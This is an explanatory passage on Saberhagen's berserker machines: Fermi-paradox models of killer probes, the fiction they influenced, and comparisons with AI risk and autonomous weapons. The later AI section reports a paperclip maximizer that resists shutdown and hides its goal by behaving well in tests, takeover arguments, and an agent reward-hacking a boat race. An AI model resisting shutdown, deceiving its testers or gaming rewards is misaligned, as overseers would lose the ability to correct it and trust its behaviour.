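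Those who stay could try to keep quiet, but everyone benefits from silence and anyone can spoil it, so they might need strong central policing of their star system to enforce it. They could also stay quiet until their technology stops improving, then grow as fast as they can and send out between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ colony probes before an enemy arrives. Or they could send a single probe to a distant system, have it make a lot of noise there and watch what happens.

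An attacker has problems too. The newcomers' signal may be a trap, and the attacker may wonder why it should be the one to attack when others could. Those who hold back may be waiting near the target to catch whoever attacks. A probe sent to find out where the newcomers came from has to slow down to investigate, which gives its enemies a better chance to catch it and trace it home.

Hanson concluded that the best strategy is to expand as aggressively as possible, though he called this an intuition and wanted a simulation to check it. If he was right, the berserker hypothesis has another difficulty, because civilisations that guessed the danger would scatter before the berserkers arrived, and a galaxy where even a few civilisations escaped should not look empty. But an attacker faces fewer risks if its makers are dead. Saberhagen's berserkers have no home for an enemy to find, and their order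 to kill gives them no reason to let others take the risk of attacking.

### Probes that eat probes

In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand described another possible danger, in which copying errors turn some harmless probes into predators that break up other probes for parts, until too few remain for us to notice. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), Keith Wiley objected that the predators could never catch up. The original probes spread outwards in all directions at top speed. A predator appears later, flies no faster and must also stop to copy itself, so it has always reached a smaller region than its prey.

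Forgan tested the idea by simulating 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, linked in a network along which probes could travel. At each star he used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe populations of predators and prey, such as foxes and rabbits. Without the traffic between stars, they are:

dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey probes at a star and y the number of predators, both in thousands. The prey copy themselves at rate α, up to a maximum K set by local resources. Predators eat prey at rate β, multiply by eating them at rate δ, and die at rate γ. Both populations hold steady when x = γ/δ and y = (α/β)(1 − x/K).

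In his basic run, Forgan set α to 0.6, β to 1.33, γ and δ to 1, and K to 20. The formulas then give about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Without predators, each star could have held 20,000 prey, so the predators remove 95% of them, but half a million remain across the network. With very little traffic between stars, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle at much the same totals. When Forgan varied the prey's growth rate from star to star, the numbers kept rising and falling, but the prey still survived. He concluded that predators do not solve the paradox.

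This conclusion depends more on the chosen rates than he allowed. The number of surviving prey is γ/δ, so if predators multiplied a thousand times faster for each probe they ate, the formula would leave one prey probe per star. Even one per star would still leave the problem of why we see none, but a population that small could easily die out by chance.

Yifan Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected to a different assumption. Forgan's predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits. But a mutant probe should still be able to mine asteroids, like the probe it came from. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term for this, and another for the steady conversion of prey into predators by mutation:

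dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Predators grow on raw material at rate A, which is larger than their death rate γ, and prey mutate at the small rate B. Both populations could hold steady with prey still present only if the number of predators were y = (α − B)/β and the number of prey were x = −(α − B)(A − γ)/(Bβ + δ(α − B)). This makes x negative, which is impossible. The other equilibrium has no probes of either kind, and it is unstable because any small population grows.

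In their example, the prey decline once y passes 1.98 and soon die out. The predators keep multiplying from raw material alone at a rate of 0.75, compared with 1 for the original probes before any mutation. Predators therefore replace their prey and fill the galaxy. The two models differ on whether the prey survive, but in both the galaxy ends up with plenty of probes.

The predators in both models eat other machines, and neither model includes a civilisation, so the results cannot show whether killer probes would wipe out species that build radios. Hanson nevertheless took Forgan's paper to show that "Berserkers don't explain Great Silence", in a post that appears on Fourmilab's web page *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021), which has the same title as the paper. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) also uses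 Forgan's result against Sagan and Newman's probe hunters. Those hunters are closer to what Forgan modelled, but hunters designed for the job could build more of themselves from asteroids and would not have to leave any prey alive.

### Can the copies stay accurate?

All these arguments assume that a probe can keep copying itself for thousands of generations. Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, doubted that anyone would build such a probe. He borrowed the idea of error catastrophe from cell biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are themselves partly protein, so inaccurate ribosomes make even less accurate ones until the cell fails. A probe's tools would lose accuracy in the same way as they made the next generation of tools, even with a perfect blueprint in the computer.

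In Kowald's example, each generation of probes works 5% less well than the one before, and copying stops when performance falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations (0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1). Copying takes 500 years at first and slows as the machines get worse. If stars are 5 light years apart and the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, they take 29,000 years to explore the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to explore the next 100, and they never get beyond 225 light years.

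Kowald accepted that engineers could prevent this with better quality control, but argued that they would not want to. Greater accuracy takes more time and equipment, and designers who live for a few thousand years at most have little use for results from stars that their probes will reach long after they are dead. Faster, less accurate probes would suit them better.

Ellery answers that error-correcting codes can protect the blueprint, that measurement and calibration can keep the tools accurate, and that a built-in limit on the number of generations can stop mutants from spreading. Only calibration addresses Kowald's problem, because his errors occur without any change to the software. A probe's descendants, travelling 5 light years per generation, need about 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy, so a strict limit on generations would keep them as close to home as Kowald's errors do.

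Kowald concedes that accurate probes are possible, so the dispute is mostly about motives. Non-exclusiveness is a problem for his argument, which has to hold for every species. His designers want scientific data or early warning of an attack within their own lifetimes, but a species that wanted to remove every future rival would have a reason to spend the extra resources on accuracy. If every species chose less accurate probes, killer probes could silence only the region around their makers, and the berserker hypothesis would fail.

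### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

Ellery also explains why a civilisation might attack, by treating first contact as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players can learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly, but two civilisations that meet only once and know nothing of each other don't have that chance. Ellery says that this imposes a "Berserker strategy" of destroying the other. But the conclusion depends on the payoffs. Striking first may no longer be the better choice if an attack can reveal the attacker's location, as Hanson feared.

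*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) finds another motive in relativity. Travellers heading for Earth at very nearly the speed of light could see our whole history, from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes, go by in less than a year. Dangerous rivals would seem to them to appear almost overnight, giving them strong reasons to hide or to send out berserkers. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), fear leads to restraint instead. Berserkers may be an extreme idea, but it would be quite ordinary for a civilisation to worry about creating them and to stop sending out intelligent probes once they found little that was new. This is close to Sagan and Newman's reply, and it also works only if every civilisation is cautious.

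In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev (2026) thinks caution would change how civilisations expand but not stop them. He expects advanced AI to treat uncontrolled copying as a serious risk and to send small, quiet probes with strict limits on replication. Since nobody has found even these, he thinks the simplest explanation is that no old civilisation with such technology arose close enough to reach us.

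Kipping extends the problem to other galaxies. He models anything that starts in one galaxy, spreads at a constant speed and permanently prevents observers from arising wherever it reaches, which would include berserkers that kill all life. The fraction of galaxies affected is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the average number of separate outbreaks that would have reached a given galaxy by now. At a tenth of light speed, with outbreaks possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one outbreak per million galaxies affects half the universe. Ten times as many outbreaks raise X from 0.69 to 6.9 and the fraction to 99.9%. This is one outbreak for about every 10¹⁶ stars. If the machines travel at close to light speed, one outbreak per billion galaxies is enough to affect half the universe.

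These numbers make berserkers that kill all life a poor explanation for the silence of our galaxy. If they were common enough to have silenced it, they should have spread almost everywhere, and we would have to be among the few they missed. The calculation does not rule out probes that wait to detect radio signals before attacking, because observers could still evolve on the planets they watch and survive until they began to broadcast. But such probes might have left traces nearby. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which a visiting probe's nuclear reactors could have left behind.

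## Influence on later fiction and on debates about AI and weapons

Several scientists who wrote about killer probes named Saberhagen or his berserkers. Machines like his became common in science fiction, but novelists, screenwriters and game designers mostly didn't name him. In his tribute *Fred Saberhagen* (2007), the science fiction writer Walter Jon Williams wrote that others had repeatedly "ripped off" the idea, sometimes without knowing whose it was. If so, writers could have been influenced by Saberhagen without having read him, and could sincerely deny it.

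### Borrowing with permission

The clearest case of influence is *Berserker Base* (1985), for which Saberhagen opened his setting to other authors. Poul Anderson, Edward Bryant, Stephen R. Donaldson, Larry Niven, Connie Willis and Roger Zelazny contributed stories, and Saberhagen wrote passages to connect them.

The game Starweb included berserkers before Saberhagen had agreed to it. He told Rand that when he heard about this, he wrote to the company, Flying Buffalo, and got it to state that it was using the name with his permission. He expected no money but wanted the publicity. The company gave him a free game, and he used what he learned from it in his novel *Octagon*. He recalled that the game then limited code names to six letters, so he chose a longer one for the novel to avoid using a real player's.

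Saberhagen later became more protective of the name. Clute wrote in The Independent that there were so many imitations that Saberhagen "eventually copyrighted the term". Copyright does not cover single words, but the page *The Berserker Saga* on his official site lists the name as a registered trademark. A trademark can stop people from selling rival books or games under the name, but it doesn't cover the idea of an ancient war machine that kills everything.

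### Descendants and lookalikes

According to SF Encyclopedia, the berserkers' descendants include the hostile machine intelligences in a series that Gregory Benford began in 1977, some of the machines in David Brin's "Lungfish", the attackers in Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987) and the Inhibitors in Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000). This is a critic's classification and doesn't show where each writer got the idea. Brin knew about the berserkers, since he had mentioned them by name in *Xenology* three years before "Lungfish" appeared in his 1986 collection. Benford had also thought about killer probes, but that doesn't show he took the idea from Saberhagen.

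These writers also changed what the machines do and why. In Bear's novel, a second group of machines fights the attackers and saves a few people before Earth is destroyed. The Inhibitors follow a very long-term plan that may be benevolent. In Jack McDevitt's *Cauldron* (2007), the objects ravaging the galaxy are berserkers only by accident, and the Architects in Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Shards of Earth* (2021) reshape planets without caring who lives on them.

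The best-known disputed case is "The Doomsday Machine", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode about a huge planet-eating weapon whose makers are long dead. Clute counted *Star Trek* episodes among the imitations, but Norman Spinrad, who wrote this one, said in the interview *"Doomsday" & More With Norman Spinrad, Part 1* that he had not been conscious of Saberhagen's work and had deliberately followed *Moby-Dick*. He based the script on an unpublished novelette, which he said was older than the Berserker stories.

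Spinrad had imagined something with tentacles that might be either a machine or an artificial organism. The production couldn't afford that, so the crew filmed what he called "a wind sock dipped in cement". He admitted that the result looked more like a berserker than what he had written. Spinrad is our only source for the novelette's date, but the story clearly draws on *Moby-Dick*. Publishers Weekly pointed out that Saberhagen drew on the same book in *Blue Death*.

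The blog Skulls in the Stars describes strong connections between the berserkers and the savage robots of the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*. It also calls the berserkers the most likely source of the Reapers in *Mass Effect*, starships that exterminate intelligent life about every 50,000 years, but reports finding no acknowledgement from the designers. A reader of the blog supplied better evidence by pointing out that an admiral in the games has a ship called the *Qwib-Qwib*. Zelazny had used that name in *Berserker Base* for a machine built to hunt berserkers, and it is hard to see where else the designers could have found it.

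Other links are guesses. In *Berserker*, a reader, CDR_Bill (2016), wondered whether Saberhagen inspired the Borg, the part-machine collective of later *Star Trek* series. People have made similar suggestions about the Death Star and the Terminator, but none of the creators seems to have confirmed them. The credits of *The Terminator* acknowledge a different science fiction writer, Harlan Ellison, after a legal dispute.

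### What the critics thought

Critics have generally thought the idea better than the stories. SF Encyclopedia suggests that the myth as a whole has more force than any single story. Its article on Saberhagen calls the first story "roughly told but memorable", considers the first five books the strongest and picks *Berserker Man* as perhaps the best. Clute, who wrote that article, also said in his obituary of Saberhagen that the idea was far more vivid in the early short stories than in the long run of sequels.

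Reviewers of the later novels disagreed with him and with one another. Publishers Weekly thought *Blue Death* one of the best in the series and called *Berserker Kill* "smart, fast-moving". Kirkus Reviews (1993) also liked *Berserker Kill* but complained that it spent too long on virtual reality.

Publishers Weekly's review of *Berserker Fury* (1997) was much harsher. The reviewer disliked the flat writing and a climax that read like the Battle of Midway moved into space, but still called the berserkers "one of the seminal concepts of military SF". Saberhagen had told Rand that the Midway parallel was intentional and that his publisher wanted it. Kirkus Reviews (1997) expected the "reliable formula" to please fans. Kirkus Reviews (2003) called *Shiva in Steel*, published five years earlier, "an awesome disappointment", but Roland Green of *Booklist*, quoted in *Saberhagen, Fred 1930–*, had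 admired what an old professional could do with worn-out ideas.

Two of the later plots support Clute's complaint that the sequels weakened the premise. In *Berserker Kill*, people meet surviving Builders and ally with them. In *Berserker Fury*, humans have hacked into the berserkers' programming. Much of the fear in the early stories comes from having nobody left to ask about the machines and no way to read their plans, and these novels remove those sources of fear.

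Critics also saw the berserkers as a reflection of humanity. Gerald Jonas of the *New York Times* called them "worthy stand-ins for the darker side of human nature". Clute went further, writing that many twenty-first-century writers see the human race itself as the berserker. Saberhagen's name has faded faster than his idea. Black Gate's *G.W. Thomas on Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers* describes him as largely forgotten, although according to his official site the berserkers have never been out of print.

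### Berserkers and paperclip maximizers

People who write about AI risk usually start with a machine very different from the Berserkers, the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. This AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the goal is meant to sound harmless, to show that even a competently designed AI could destroy humanity without malice.

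*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) likewise places the danger in indifference, and reports that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) adds that it hardly matters whether we call such a machine aggressive. It would kill because it had calculated that killing was an efficient step. A berserker doesn't need to hate anyone either, but in other ways the two machines differ:

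| | Berserker | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The Builders ordered it to destroy life, as a weapon of war | Its makers asked for paperclips and left out everything else they cared about |
| Killing | The goal itself | A side effect of collecting material and removing obstacles |
| Stopping or correcting it | The Builders could not turn it off, or did not know how | It resists, because it can make no paperclips once it is off |
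| Deception | It hides its tactics, but its enemies know its purpose | It may hide its purpose until nobody can stop it |

The Builders could have avoided the disaster by not ordering their machines to kill. A rule against such orders would not have helped the makers of the paperclip maximizer, because nobody would have objected to an order to make paperclips.

Berserkers and the machines that worry AI theorists are more alike in how they would respond to an attempt to switch them off. A berserker that expects to sterilise ten more planets if it keeps running, and none if it stops, has a reason to protect itself even if the Builders never told it to survive. Almost any goal gives a machine the same reason, so some AI theorists expect machines to protect themselves even when their designers never asked for it.

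Saberhagen's characters know that a berserker wants to kill them, though they may wonder why it wants to play checkers. The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, could deceive people about its goal by behaving well in tests, and they could release it without learning what that goal was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the current argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, so a system can end up with goals that nobody chose or noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if such a system became far more capable than people, it would take the resources it needed for those goals, and humanity would die as a result. Its developers would have even less control than the paperclip makers, whose machine at least had the goal they gave it.

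*The Problem* (2025), another statement of the case, quotes the AI company Anthropic's danger threshold for AI that can replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. The berserkers of the later stories would meet it. Critics mainly dispute how likely an AI takeover is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely.

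Real systems have departed from their makers' intentions in much smaller ways. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI described an AI agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players. Unlike the Builders, who deliberately ordered their machines to kill, OpenAI had mistakenly rewarded something other than the racing it wanted.

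### Who cites Saberhagen

Few writers on AI safety or autonomous weapons cite Saberhagen by name. Hanson has written about both AI and aliens, but he mentions berserkers as an explanation for why we have seen no sign of aliens. In *Avoiding the AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay against autonomous weapons, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere worries that our creations might "go golem, Skynet, berserker, Frankenstein or second variety on us". He uses "berserker" as shorthand for a creation that turns on its makers and doesn't mention Saberhagen, though he discusses Dick's "Second Variety" at length.

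Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, includes several works of fiction but not the Berserker stories. He chose works that introduced new ideas, and when a reader suggested *The Terminator*, he asked what important idea it had added. He listed Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which machines told to guard people from harm take over their lives and lobotomise those who resist, and Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program improves itself, seeks resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. He may have passed over Saberhagen because both of these stories involve goals that go wrong or stay hidden, whereas the berserkers openly pursue the goal the Builders gave them.

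People debating autonomous weapons usually cite *The Terminator*. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) found references to it throughout press coverage of "killer robots", along with references to *Battlestar Galactica* and *RoboCop*. According to a review in Undark (2018), Paul Scharre, whose book *Army of None* is about autonomous weapons, wondered how the debate would have gone without the *Terminator* films.

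### The debate over autonomous weapons

Saberhagen's stories raise several of the same problems as this debate, even where nobody mentions him. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A berserker fits this definition, but it has also escaped all control. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) describe weapons entirely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility so far.

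Autonomous weapons are hard to recall partly because of the same features that make them attractive. LaBossiere points out that an enemy can interfere more easily with a remotely controlled machine than with an autonomous one. But a weapon that needs no radio link may not have one that its owners could use to call it off. Autonomy also lets an army use more machines than it has people to control, so there would be more of them to stop.

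Telling friend from enemy is a harder problem for real weapons than for berserkers, which are programmed to kill both. LaBossiere considers electronic identification for friendly troops, but an enemy could copy or subvert it, and civilians would not carry it. A weapon that attacked everyone without the right signal would therefore attack civilians. To spare them, it would need to recognise who is fighting as well as whose side they are on.

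Limits on targets can also fail because someone removes them. LaBossiere imagines a losing side that takes the restrictions off its weapons and lets them attack indiscriminately. The berserker's masters in the first story meant to use it in much the same way. Two armies of machines could also escalate a war faster than their commanders could respond. At the Stone Place, both sides leave the shooting to computers because no person can follow it, although Saberhagen's human commander still decides when to attack.

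Bächle and Bareis note that many people in the debate over autonomous weapons want strict regulation or a global ban. Governments have agreed to less. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not extend this to other weapons.

### Is a story evidence?

Some people have argued that fear of autonomous weapons is a product of science fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky objects more broadly to using fiction as evidence, although he considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. He complains that people treat films such as *The Terminator* almost as history, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here too.

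A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely. If a scenario depends on five independent details, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3% (0.5⁵). A short label such as "the Matrix" or "berserker" hides this by making several assumptions seem like one.

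Yudkowsky also explains the problem in terms of information. One bit of evidence can halve the number of equally likely possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one from 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits, only four are left. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped almost all the work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention. The question also leads people to discuss who would win a war between humans and robots instead of the other kinds of mind that someone might build.

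Saberhagen gave the berserkers their weaknesses and their ability to multiply because the series needed them, so these traits are not evidence of how a real machine would behave.

LaBossiere accepts that an argument from fiction is weak at best, since authors decide whether the machines in their stories turn on people or befriend them. But he thinks stories can still supply plausible scenarios. The Atlantic Council (2015), in a publication from its Art of Future Warfare project, similarly valued science fiction more as a "mental laboratory" for problems we might otherwise overlook than for its predictions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) turns scenes from fiction into test questions for robots. In one, a machine sent to kill a woman can target everyone with her name in the phone book, as in *The Terminator*, or choose an alternative such as considering the consequences first. The test can show which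 action a system picks even if no such machine ever exists.

Two examples in *There Will Be War!* (Gray, 1994) show the difference between getting an idea from fiction and taking fiction as proof. The physicist Leo Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, by 1932, and it started him thinking about nuclear chain reactions. Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real" to him when he heard that scientists had split the uranium atom, so his reason for believing them came from physics. In 1988 the vice-presidential candidate Dan Quayle cited a Tom Clancy thriller in support of anti-satellite missiles, although Clancy's invented war could not show that the missiles would work.

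The boxes of beads that learn a game in Saberhagen's first Berserker story pass the same test as Szilard's idea. Anyone who doubts that they can learn can build a set and play against it, as Gardner's readers did. There is no such evidence for the berserker that the boxes play against in the story.
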